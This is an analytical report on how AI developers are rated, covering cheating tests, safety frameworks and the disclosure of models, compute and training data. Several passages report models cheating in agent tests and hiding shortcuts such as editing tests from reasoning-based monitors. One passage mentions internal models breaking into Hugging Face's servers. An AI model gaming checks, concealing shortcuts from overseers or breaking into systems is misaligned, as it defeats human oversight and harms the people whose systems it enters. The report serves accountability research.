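These results describe particular models, and a developer's models can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for its Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model can also do badly on one test and well on another. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cheated less than Google's newest models, but Faisal reports that Google's were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

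A developer can't avoid a bad result in these tests by withholding information, but testers still need some disclosure because they can't examine internal models or the security of model weights themselves. They also need to know how the developer trained the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks that companies use to measure alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

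Private test items stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but not on similar ones. Suppose A-1 cheats in 2% of runs and B-1 in 10%. If A trained its model on hundreds of scenarios much like Gray Swan's and B did not, A-1 may still cheat as often as B-1 in situations neither developer prepared for. A rater would have to ask both developers about their training before judging the models' general honesty.

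Gray Swan also has a commercial interest. According to Faisal, it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. US credit raters must disclose who paid them, and under a similar rule, readers of the tracker could see which of the tested developers are Gray Swan's customers.

### Why the rankings disagree

The four ratings measure different things, so a company can do well on one and badly on another. The table compares four companies that appear in all four ratings. For openness, the table gives the average score of the group in which Wan and colleagues place the company, or the company's own score where that is more informative.

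| Company | Openness, out of 100 | Written commitments | Expert opinion, out of 4.3 | Runs in which a leading model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle group, average 36 | 34% | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | Middle group, average 36 | 33% | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | Middle group, average 36 | 20% | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

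xAI comes last of the four in every column, so the ratings don't contradict each other completely. The order of the others depends on the question. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses nearly everything that OpenAI does and more besides, and Anthropic also leads on commitments and expert opinion. Yet OpenAI's model cheated less.

Meta, which isn't in the table, scored slightly above Google DeepMind for its written commitments but well below it with the expert panel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes the first result to the wording of the two companies' documents. Meta's is more explicit about how a threat could develop and how the company will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave the company discretion. The panel could also consider research, testing and the companies' records of harm.

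Even within the AI Safety Index, Meta scored higher than Alibaba Cloud for safety frameworks (C- versus D-) but lower for current harms (D- versus C-). Meta has published a safety framework, while Alibaba Cloud has not. On current harms, Alibaba Cloud's models did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected, and a reviewer criticised Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury verdict against it.

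Ratings are also harder to compare when they cover different versions of a company's framework. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 version, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers assessed the replacement, and one complained that Anthropic had retreated from its commitment to pause development on its own if necessary. The reviewers still gave Anthropic the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-.

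A company that buys AI agents may care most about cheating, while an insurer may care more about what a developer has promised to do when a model becomes dangerous. Each can use the rating that covers its concern. An average of all four ratings would be much less useful, because a high score for a well-written policy could offset a low score for a model that cheats in half its runs.

### Whether the ratings reward publishing

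A developer with a poor grade might object that these ratings reward publishing rather than safety. Suppose developer A publishes a long and impressive security policy, while developer B protects its model weights better but publishes nothing about it. A grader who works from public documents will rate A higher.

SaferAI concedes that this can happen with its own scores. Companies are also justified in withholding some safety information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. A rating that penalised every omission would push companies to publish information that is safer kept private.

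The objection doesn't apply to the transparency index as long as readers take it as a measure of openness. SaferAI replies that companies should publish the practices it scores, because a framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. On this view, a vague framework has failed even if the company behaves well. This seems right for decisions such as when to pause development, because outsiders can't hold a company to them unless it has committed itself in advance. It is less convincing for security, where published details could help a thief.

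SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers and system cards. Its later ratings use only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more than small ones, which gave them an advantage.

There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra defends publication on the grounds that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. On this view, publishing evidence contributes to safety, though the company that publishes most isn't necessarily the safest.

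The AI Safety Index provides some evidence against the objection, because publishing did not always help the companies it grades. Meta's whistleblowing policy earned reasonable marks for quality, but reviewers lowered the company's grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use of its models. It admitted that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that did not disclose the timing avoided that criticism, whether or not they had done the same, so in this case the index gave companies a reason to publish less.

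Answering the institute's survey counts in a company's favour, since it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, a change from F to A+ on that indicator would add 0.43 to the domain grade and about 0.07 to the overall grade. That is too small to explain Anthropic's large lead over Mistral, but it is more than the 0.01 by which Z.ai, which answered, finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The indirect effect is probably larger, because the answers also provide evidence for other indicators, such as those on whistleblowing and external testing.

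If companies can ignore a survey, the rater can't tell whether a low score reflects weak security or a missing answer. If every rated developer had to answer, and could do so confidentially where publication would be dangerous, the rater could compare their security. Any difference in their scores would then reflect how they guard their model weights.

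## Identifying the model, system and developer being rated

If developer A describes its public chat assistant and developer B describes the bare model it sells to other companies, a rater cannot compare their answers to the same questions, however complete they are. The rater therefore has to start with a precise claim, such as "A's assistant, as offered through the public interface, poses a low risk of aiding a cyberattack", and work out from it what each developer must disclose.

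### From the claim to the list

"As offered" means the assistant with the instructions, tools and filters that real users get, so the rater needs to know all three. "Through the public interface" excludes staff tools and special versions for partners, but the rater can exclude these only after learning that they exist. The rater also needs test results to assess "aiding" and a scale to define "low."

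An item belongs on the list if a difference in it could change the grade, or if the rater needs it to confirm that the tested system is the one in use. For this claim, the electricity used by A's data centres meets neither condition. A tool that lets the assistant run code meets the first, because an assistant that can carry out an attack may be more useful to a criminal than one that can only describe it.

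Kalkar and colleagues call the limits of such a claim its evaluation boundary. Their record of the boundary covers:

- the version, its components and the systems it connects to
- its purpose, and its permitted and excluded uses
- its users, the people it affects and the decisions that humans keep
- the data and outside tools that influence its results
- the controls on it
- whatever the evaluator did not examine

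If a tester had no access to A's code-running tool, for example, the record should state that the finding doesn't cover it.

Kalkar and colleagues also want the evaluator to record the question, the version and the methods before testing begins. Otherwise A could test five configurations and then write the claim to fit whichever did best. If five risky configurations each have a 20% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

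### Versions and parent models

A product name is a poor identifier because a developer can replace the weights behind it without renaming the product. A better identifier is a hash, a short string that a program computes from the file of weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Developers often run compressed versions of a model to save money, and each version has its own hash, so the developer should list the hash of every version in service.

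The rater also needs to know whether the developer started from someone else's model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison had noted in October 2025 that a Cursor researcher avoided users' questions about the first Composer's base model. Cursor now names Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5.

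A new model can inherit flaws from the model it was built on. A rater that didn't know Cursor's product used Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to ask Moonshot how it trained that model. Building on another company's model also makes it harder to decide who the developer is. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot says that Cursor uses Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI, so three companies were involved in one product.

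EU guidelines offer a workable test for who counts as the developer of a modified model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model may become a provider (the EU's term for the responsible developer) if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, so Cursor's own training used about three times the original compute, well above the threshold. A rater could treat Cursor as the developer of Composer 2 and still require it to disclose that Moonshot developed the base model.

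### Configurations, changes and internal models

System instructions, tools and filters are the obvious parts of a configuration. Brundage and colleagues add several that a developer might forget to list: rules that route requests among models, memory, the databases and search engines the system consults, limits on how often a user can send requests, and the thresholds that trigger monitoring alarms. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, matters for the cyberattack claim because an attacker looking for flaws in a large program wants a model that can read much of it together. Settings such as how long the model may reason can also change its performance.

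The developer has to give these details for each access route. A-1 might reach users through A's own app, a programming interface and a partner's cloud service, with a different filter on each. A dated change log lets the rater match each test to a configuration. If A loosened a filter on 3 May, the April tests were run on a system that no longer exists, so the rating may have expired.

A claim about the public interface doesn't cover models that only the company's own staff and agents use, but those models matter for any claim about the company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 were internal. According to Mayer Brown (2025), California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries go to the state, so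 a rater needs its own list of internal models, showing when each came into use and what it is permitted to do.

### Counting training compute

Training compute belongs on the list of disclosures because it helps determine which laws apply and gives the rater a rough idea of how well a model should perform. If a model does much worse on hacking tests than others with similar compute, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. But compute is a poor measure of danger or even of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

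Suppose B-1 has 480 billion parameters but uses only 200 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Models with this design, called a mixture of experts, send each token through only some parts of the network. B trained B-1 on 10 trillion tokens. As *Neural Thickets* (2026) explains, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another four. With N for active parameters and D for training tokens, this gives the common "6ND" rule:

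C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶. If B had used all 480 billion parameters in the formula, it would have reported 2.9 × 10²⁵. The gap is much wider for Kimi K2.5, which has about 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time.

The 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations cover only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is trained to produce more like the good ones. Suppose B-1 generates 5 trillion tokens this way. *Neural Thickets* counts eight operations per parameter and token for GRPO, a common method. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a count of ten for the same method, because it includes a further pass through the model during the update. B's total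 would be 2.0 × 10²⁵ by the first count and 2.2 × 10²⁵ by the second, a difference due only to how operations are counted. Another method, PPO, uses more computation because it also trains a second network to judge the answers. It takes 14 operations per parameter and token, which would bring the total to 2.6 × 10²⁵.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) points out that if a model needs R attempts to produce one correct answer, the developer pays for all R, including the discarded answers.

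A compute figure that omits this later training can leave out most of the total. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If pretraining made up a quarter of B-1's total compute, as it did for Composer 2, the total would be 4.8 × 10²⁵.

The 6ND rule also ignores the operations that relate each token to others in its context. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat these as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Every large language model meets that condition, so the condition seems to be a mistake. The Commission cites a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for the rule, but that paper compares the context with the width of the network's layers, which is usually in the thousands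 or tens of thousands. By that standard, the omission is small for a context of 8,000 tokens and serious for a million.

### Why the counting method matters

California and the European Commission count training compute differently. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Commission also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, training reward models and training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from.

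*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to drop the rule on synthetic data. It argues that the compute spent generating data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in training. Tracking this compute may well be awkward, but if developers could leave it out, a developer that moved work from training to data generation would appear to have used less compute.

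Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 hours of chip time, at a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip. At an assumed 50% of peak speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the research group Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. The pretraining range would give 2.0 to 4.6 × 10²³ operations for the same chips and hours.

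Epoch AI found that companies spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Leaving out failed experiments is reasonable when rating a model, because they leave no trace in its weights. Someone rating the whole company would also want to know its total research compute.

The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate compute if the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. B's actual compute could therefore be anywhere from 0.84 × 10²⁵ to 1.56 × 10²⁵, given its reported 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the EU threshold lies inside that range. Two developers that report the same figure could differ in actual compute by a factor of almost two.

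Reporting compute separately for each stage would solve much of this, because a rater that disagrees with a developer about what counts could add or remove a stage and recalculate the total. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, breaks down compute by stage using the Commission's hardware formula. It lists separately the 32 chips that scored answers during each reinforcement-learning stage. It also discloses that utilisation measured on the small model informed the estimates for the large one.

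### When a true finding misleads

Suppose a tester finds that A-1, with its filter on, gives useful help with only 1% of requests for attack code. The finding is correct. But A's assistant sends a random 10% of conversations to an older model with no such filter, which helps with 20% of these requests. The assistant as a whole helps with

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%,

almost three times the rate the tester found. A determined attacker can keep starting new conversations until one reaches the older model. After ten, the chance of having reached it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

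Brundage and colleagues use "configuration drift" for the abstraction error in which the tested configuration doesn't match the one in use. In "portfolio blindness", the evaluator examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses others, such as preview versions for partners or weights that run in a customer's data centre. Weak security behind a well-protected product is also a practical concern, since thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two leading AI companies.

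A finding about a system can also give a wrong impression of its model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that auditing the controls around a model can show whether the company would detect jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A monitor that detects 95% of successful jailbreaks misses 5 if there are 100 and 5,000 if there are 100,000.

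Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to a defined service. This takes less work than examining the whole company, but readers may still take a good grade for company A's assistant as a good grade for the company. If the rater had a full list of A's versions, access routes and internal models, it could at least state beside the grade which of them the grade doesn't cover.

### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms

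The list also depends on which harms the rating covers. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and not on bias, misinformation or privacy. A California Assembly analysis includes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers risks such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

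Brundage and colleagues argue for concentrating on frontier developers because the newest models are the least understood and improving a model benefits every product built on it. The audits they propose extend beyond catastrophes to misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which SB 53 leaves out. They checked these categories against 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The only incidents that didn't fit either didn't involve frontier AI or, like a book with invented citations, did no very significant harm.

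Much of what Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to study falls under that last exception. They object that a focus on catastrophe lets developers set the agenda, while known and more common harms fall far below the legal thresholds. A company that adopts AI needs to know whether it works reliably for its own staff and customers, which the company can't learn from tests of whether the underlying model helps with bioweapons.

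Much of this dispute is about who will use the rating. An insurer covering a developer against a disaster needs to know about internal models, training compute and the least restricted access route. A bank choosing a loan adviser built on B-1 needs little of that. It needs the exact version and change log from B, but its own staff have the instructions, the customer data the adviser reads and the rules on when a person can overrule it.

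One disclosure schedule can serve both purposes if the ratings share the same identity items and each adds the other items it needs. The grades should stay separate so that a chatbot's reliability can't offset weak protection against cyberattacks.

### Rows for the disclosure schedule

The rows below replace the single compute figure in the earlier example with a separate figure for each stage. A developer that does not provide an answer for a row enters "not measured" or "withheld" and gives the reason.

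| Item | What counts | Format | Recipient | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated claim | Subject, risk, access route and exclusions | One sentence and a list of exclusions, dated before testing | Public | Rater compares the date with the test records |
| Version | Every copy of the weights in service, including compressed copies | Name, release date and hash | Public: name and date. Rater: hash | Auditor recomputes the hash |
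| Parent models | Models whose weights the developer reused or merged, and teacher models | Name, version, developer and share of compute | Public | Auditor reads the training records |
| Architecture and size | Type of network; total and active parameters | Two significant figures | Public: ranges. Rater: figures | Auditor inspects the model's configuration file |
| Training compute | Pretraining, synthetic data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning; abandoned runs excluded | Operations for each stage, with the method and whether measured or estimated | Public: total to the nearest power of ten. Rater and regulator: full figures | Auditor compares the figures with computing records |
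| Context length | Longest context in training and longest available to users | Tokens | Public | Rater tests the user limit; auditor checks the training figure |
| Instructions, tools and data sources | Everything the developer adds on each access route | Full text and a list of permissions | Public: summary. Rater: full | Auditor compares them with the live system |
| Filters, routing and monitoring | All rules in force on each access route | List with thresholds | Rater | Auditor inspects the live settings |
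| Access routes and settings | Every way that anyone outside the company can use the model | List with usage limits and default settings | Public | Rater tries a sample |
| Internal models | Any model that staff or agents use without a public release | Hash, start date, compute and permissions | Rater and regulator | Auditor compares the list with computing records |
| Change log | Any change to the rows above | Date, old entry and new entry | Public: date and type. Rater: full | Auditor traces a sample of changes in internal records |

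## Disclosing training data and training methods

Once a rater knows which weights it is grading, it can test them, and for many questions a test is better evidence than a description of the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) points out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can, for instance, give rare examples more weight during training. But no test can show whether the developer had the right to use a book, and test scores are misleading if the model was trained on the questions.

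### Where the data came from

The sources of the data matter most for legal risk. A developer that calls its data "publicly available" might mean books whose authors gave them away or pirated copies of books on sale. In the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge found that training on books could be lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note.

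A rater needs the name and version of each dataset, the websites the developer crawled, and how it obtained the rest of its data. Common Crawl, for example, is a public archive of web pages released in dated versions. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers name such well-known datasets but not the version they used, so outsiders can't look up which pages were included.

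Licensing information helps a buyer judge how much of a product a lawsuit could threaten. The statement "We license data from partners" is true whether licences cover 1% or 90% of the training text. It is more useful to disclose what shares of the text are licensed, in the public domain, or used under a legal exception.

Collection dates help readers judge test scores. If a test came out in June and a model's newest training data dates from March, the model can't have trained on the published questions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, gives the latest collection date by saying that "some data" was "collected no later than 6 August 2026". Taken literally, that wording would allow for other data to be newer. The summary also says that OpenAI's crawling began around March 2013, although the company did not exist until December 2015.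 Someone else may have collected the earliest pages, but readers can't tell.

### What the data contains

Knowing each language's share of the training data helps a rater predict where a model will be unreliable. Suppose developers A and B each train on 10 trillion tokens, and Polish makes up 1% of A's data and 0.01% of B's. That is 100 billion tokens against 1 billion, yet both could truthfully call their data multilingual, as OpenAI does. A rater with the percentages would know to test B-1 in Polish. The percentages should count text each time the model trains on it. If code is 1% of the stored data but the model trains on it five times and on everything else once, code makes up nearly 5% of the training.

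Information about personal data in the training set helps raters judge privacy risks, such as whether someone could get the model to reveal a stranger's address. OpenAI says it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", but that description would fit a filter that removed anywhere from 10% to 99.9% of home addresses. Raters need to know what the filter looks for and how much it misses in a hand-checked sample.

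For catastrophic risk, the most useful disclosure is what the developer deliberately removed from the training data. A developer might filter out papers on making viruses more transmissible, so that the model is less useful to an attacker who gets past its safeguards. If the raw data contains 100,000 such papers, a filter that catches 99% leaves 1,000 and one that catches 90% leaves 10,000, yet both developers could say that they filter hazardous biology. The rater needs to know the filtered topics and the miss rate, but in confidence, because attackers could use a public list of the removed papers to find them.

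### Data from models, customers and paid workers

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates. Like reused weights, it can pass one model's faults to another, so a rater that finds a weakness in one model needs to know which others were trained on its output. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't name the "specialized internal and third-party models" it also used. If B used one of the same third-party models, B-1 and GPT-6 Astra might fail in the same way, and outsiders wouldn't know why.

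A bank that builds a loan adviser on B-1 will want to know whether its customers' conversations will train the next model. To answer that, the rater needs to know which products' conversations are used for training, the default setting for each product and how to opt out. A simple yes or no can mislead. OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, but had trained it on interactions with its other products, which it says include ChatGPT and Codex. Both answers can be true, because few people can have used the model before its release, but anyone who read only the first would wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained the model on users' interactions at all.

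People also write and grade training examples. "Human feedback" could mean doctors correcting medical answers or casual workers choosing the more pleasing of two answers. The instructions given to these workers show what the developer wanted the model to learn, and the workers' languages and expertise limit what they could judge. Their pay and conditions support a separate judgement about the company as an employer. Shen and colleagues cite reports of Kenyan workers who did traumatic labelling work without job security, conditions that nobody could discover by querying the model.

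### When a model has seen the test

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and 40 of them were in A-1's training data. A-1 gets 95% of the leaked questions right and 60% of the others, which makes 38 + 96 = 134 correct answers, or 67%. On questions it hasn't seen, it scores 60%. In general, if a fraction f of the questions has leaked, and the model scores m on those and c on the clean ones, the reported score is

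c + f × (m − c) = 60% + 0.2 × (95% − 60%) = 67%.

If B-1 scores 65% with no leaks, the raw scores put the two models in the wrong order.

An outsider would struggle to notice that leaked questions had raised a model's score from 60% to 67% on a 200-question test. The standard error of a 60% score on that many questions is about 3.5 points, so 67% is only two standard errors too high, and the outsider doesn't know that the right figure is 60%. A rater who had the list of leaked questions and the result on each question would find a 35-point gap between the leaked questions and the rest, which is more than six standard errors. The rater could then report the 60%.

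The correction depends on finding all the leaked questions. If the search finds only 20 of the 40, the "cleaned" score is 115 out of 180, or 64%. The leaked questions may also be easier than the rest. If A-1 could have answered 75% of them without having seen them, its fair score on the whole test would be 63%, so dropping them would underrate it. The rater can check whether the leaked questions are easier by trying them on models whose training ended before the test came out.

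The simplest search looks for runs of words that a question shares with the training data. It misses paraphrases, translations and even copies with small changes. For example, a search that flags any shared run of 13 words would miss a copy of a 39-word question if someone had changed the 13th, 26th and 39th words. Shen and colleagues also describe research showing that a model can piece together a passage word for word from fragments, even if the passage never appeared in its training data. A model that recites a test question may therefore not have trained on it.

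Raters without access to the training data can examine the model instead. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar new text, so a rater can compare the probabilities for a test's published questions with those for freshly written ones. This comparison requires access to the model's probabilities and is unreliable when many sources contain similar text. Test authors can also include a canary, a unique string that should appear nowhere else, in the test file. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data almost certainly included the file, but a developer could delete the string and still train on the questions.

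Searching the training data is the better method. Shen and colleagues use "membership access" to mean that the developer tells people whether the documents they submit are in the training data. A rater with a private test can't submit its questions without revealing them to the developer. An auditor working inside the developer's systems could instead run the search and report only the matches.

A developer can also train on tasks that resemble the test without copying it, as with Gray Swan's private scenarios, and no text search will find them. OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals to create data "representing real-world knowledge work" for GPT-6 Astra, and a rater that tests office tasks should know how similar that data is to its test. The rater should also know whether the developer paid for a test or saw it early, since Shen and colleagues report that developers have begun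 making exclusive deals for data, including test sets.

### What training rewarded

What a model learns in reinforcement learning depends on the grader, the person or program that scores its attempts. A statement such as "We trained the model to be helpful and safe" leaves out nearly everything a rater could use. If the scores came from users, the model may have learned to flatter them. If A rewarded refusals of dangerous requests only in chat, and B also rewarded them in tasks where the model uses tools, A-1 and B-1 might do equally well in a chat test but behave very differently as agents.

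The rater also needs to know what the grader could read during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating. Suppose a shortcut, such as editing a program's tests instead of fixing the program, adds 0.5 to the model's score, and the grader subtracts 1 whenever it notices one. If the grader reads the reasoning, it might notice 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 10% of those it doesn't. On average, a shortcut the model mentions would change its score by 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and one it doesn't mention would change it by 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. Training would therefore favour unmentioned shortcuts over honest work, which leaves the score unchanged.

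*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google, in which a training run penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

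Suppose A-1 and B-1 each take 1,000 shortcuts in a test, and leave 11.2% and 36.4% of them unmentioned. A rater that counts shortcuts by reading the reasoning would find 888 for A-1 and 636 for B-1, and conclude that B-1 cheats 28% less, even though the two cheat equally often. Google's figures come from one training run, and the effect may be smaller or larger elsewhere. Even so, a rater shouldn't compare models by their reasoning until it knows whether any penalty affected that reasoning. Google applied its penalty by mistake, so a developer's written policy isn't enough to establish this. The developer also has to say whether it looked for such mistakes.

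### Two disclosure forms compared

Two laws already make developers publish information about training data. The EU's AI Act requires a summary for each general-purpose model, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its format. AB 2013, now California's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists 12 items for developers to cover but provides no template.

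| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of and link to each large one; general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and whether text, image, audio or video | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Sources or owners |
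| Crawled websites | Crawler names and behaviour; the top 10% of domains by amount of content (less for small companies) | No separate item |
| Size | One of three ranges for each of text, image, audio and video | Number of data points; ranges allowed |
| Type and language | General descriptions of both | Types of data points or labels; nothing on language |
| Dates | Latest collection date; crawling period | Collection period; date of first use |
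| Personal data | Only as part of some dataset descriptions | Whether the datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Copyright | Measures to respect opt-outs | Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent |
| Users' data | Whether used, and from which products | No separate item |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that produced it; information about others | Whether used; purpose optional |
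| Human-made data | Description | No separate item |
| Filtering | Measures to remove illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data |
| Purpose of the data | No item | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |
| Overlap with tests | No item | No item |
| Rewards and penalties | No item | No item |

The EU template is more specific about sources, and California's AB 2013 is more direct about personal data. AB 2013's question about whether the data includes copyrighted material reveals little. Copyright applies as soon as someone creates a work, so almost any developer that trains on the web must answer yes. The EU's size ranges are broad, and the middle range for text spans a factor of 10,000, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission also left the exact mix of sources out of the template to protect trade secrets.

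Neither form has an item for removing dangerous but lawful material, such as the virology papers, although a Californian developer could mention it under cleaning. This gap and the two in the last rows of the table matter more for a safety rating than anything the forms cover.

### How companies have answered

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 checks for grading the EU summaries. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives important checks more weight. The averages become two letter grades, one for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and one for usefulness (whether readers can act on it). Of the first five documents graded, the Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33%. Where it should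 have stated whether Microsoft had used public data, it stated that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could find none. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got a C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness.

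These grades measure how well a document follows the template, so a false summary could earn an A. The researchers also drop checks that don't apply, and Bria AI, which says it trains only on licensed data and so had little to fill in, scored 95% for usefulness. The two evaluators recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence that other graders would reach the same result, because the second evaluator reviewed the first one's scores instead of grading separately.

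OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer can fill in the template and still disclose little. OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of the top domains. When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, it ticked a box marked "Other", which isn't in the template. The template also requires the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that supplies more than 3% of the public data of its kind. OpenAI reports using public datasets of text, images, video and audio, but names only text from Common Crawl. If OpenAI named every large dataset, it must have used at least 34 public datasets each for images, video and audio, because 33 datasets of 3% each make up only 99% of the total. This is possible, but a rater would want to see the number of datasets.

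The California statements are even vaguer. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that lawmakers replaced a "description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary", and questions whether one collective summary is enough. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's statement more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in one short text and gives the size of their datasets as "trillions of tokens". Google's statement covers services from Ads to YouTube. A rater can't use statements about whole product ranges to compare A-1 with B-1.

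Even a detailed summary can't show that it is complete. Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a model trained on a listed text, but they can hardly find an omission without knowing what to look for. Summaries don't settle disputes about individual works either. When the Hungarian firm Like Company sued Google, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the firm's articles. He therefore treated the questions about training as hypothetical (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). A full list of crawled domains would at least have shown whether Google had collected the firm's pages.

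### Secrecy, lawsuits and privacy

xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI argues that competitors could use even an incomplete list of its sources to decide which data to gather. California replies that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. A judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and the appeal court had not ruled by late November.

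xAI's argument is strongest for the exact mix of data, which a rival could copy. It is weaker for the names of websites, whose owners can often see a developer's crawler in their own logs. Since a rater needs the mix to judge languages and subjects, the developer should supply it in confidence. The Swiss AI Initiative publishes far more than xAI does, but it has less to lose commercially, so its example doesn't prove that openness would cost xAI nothing.

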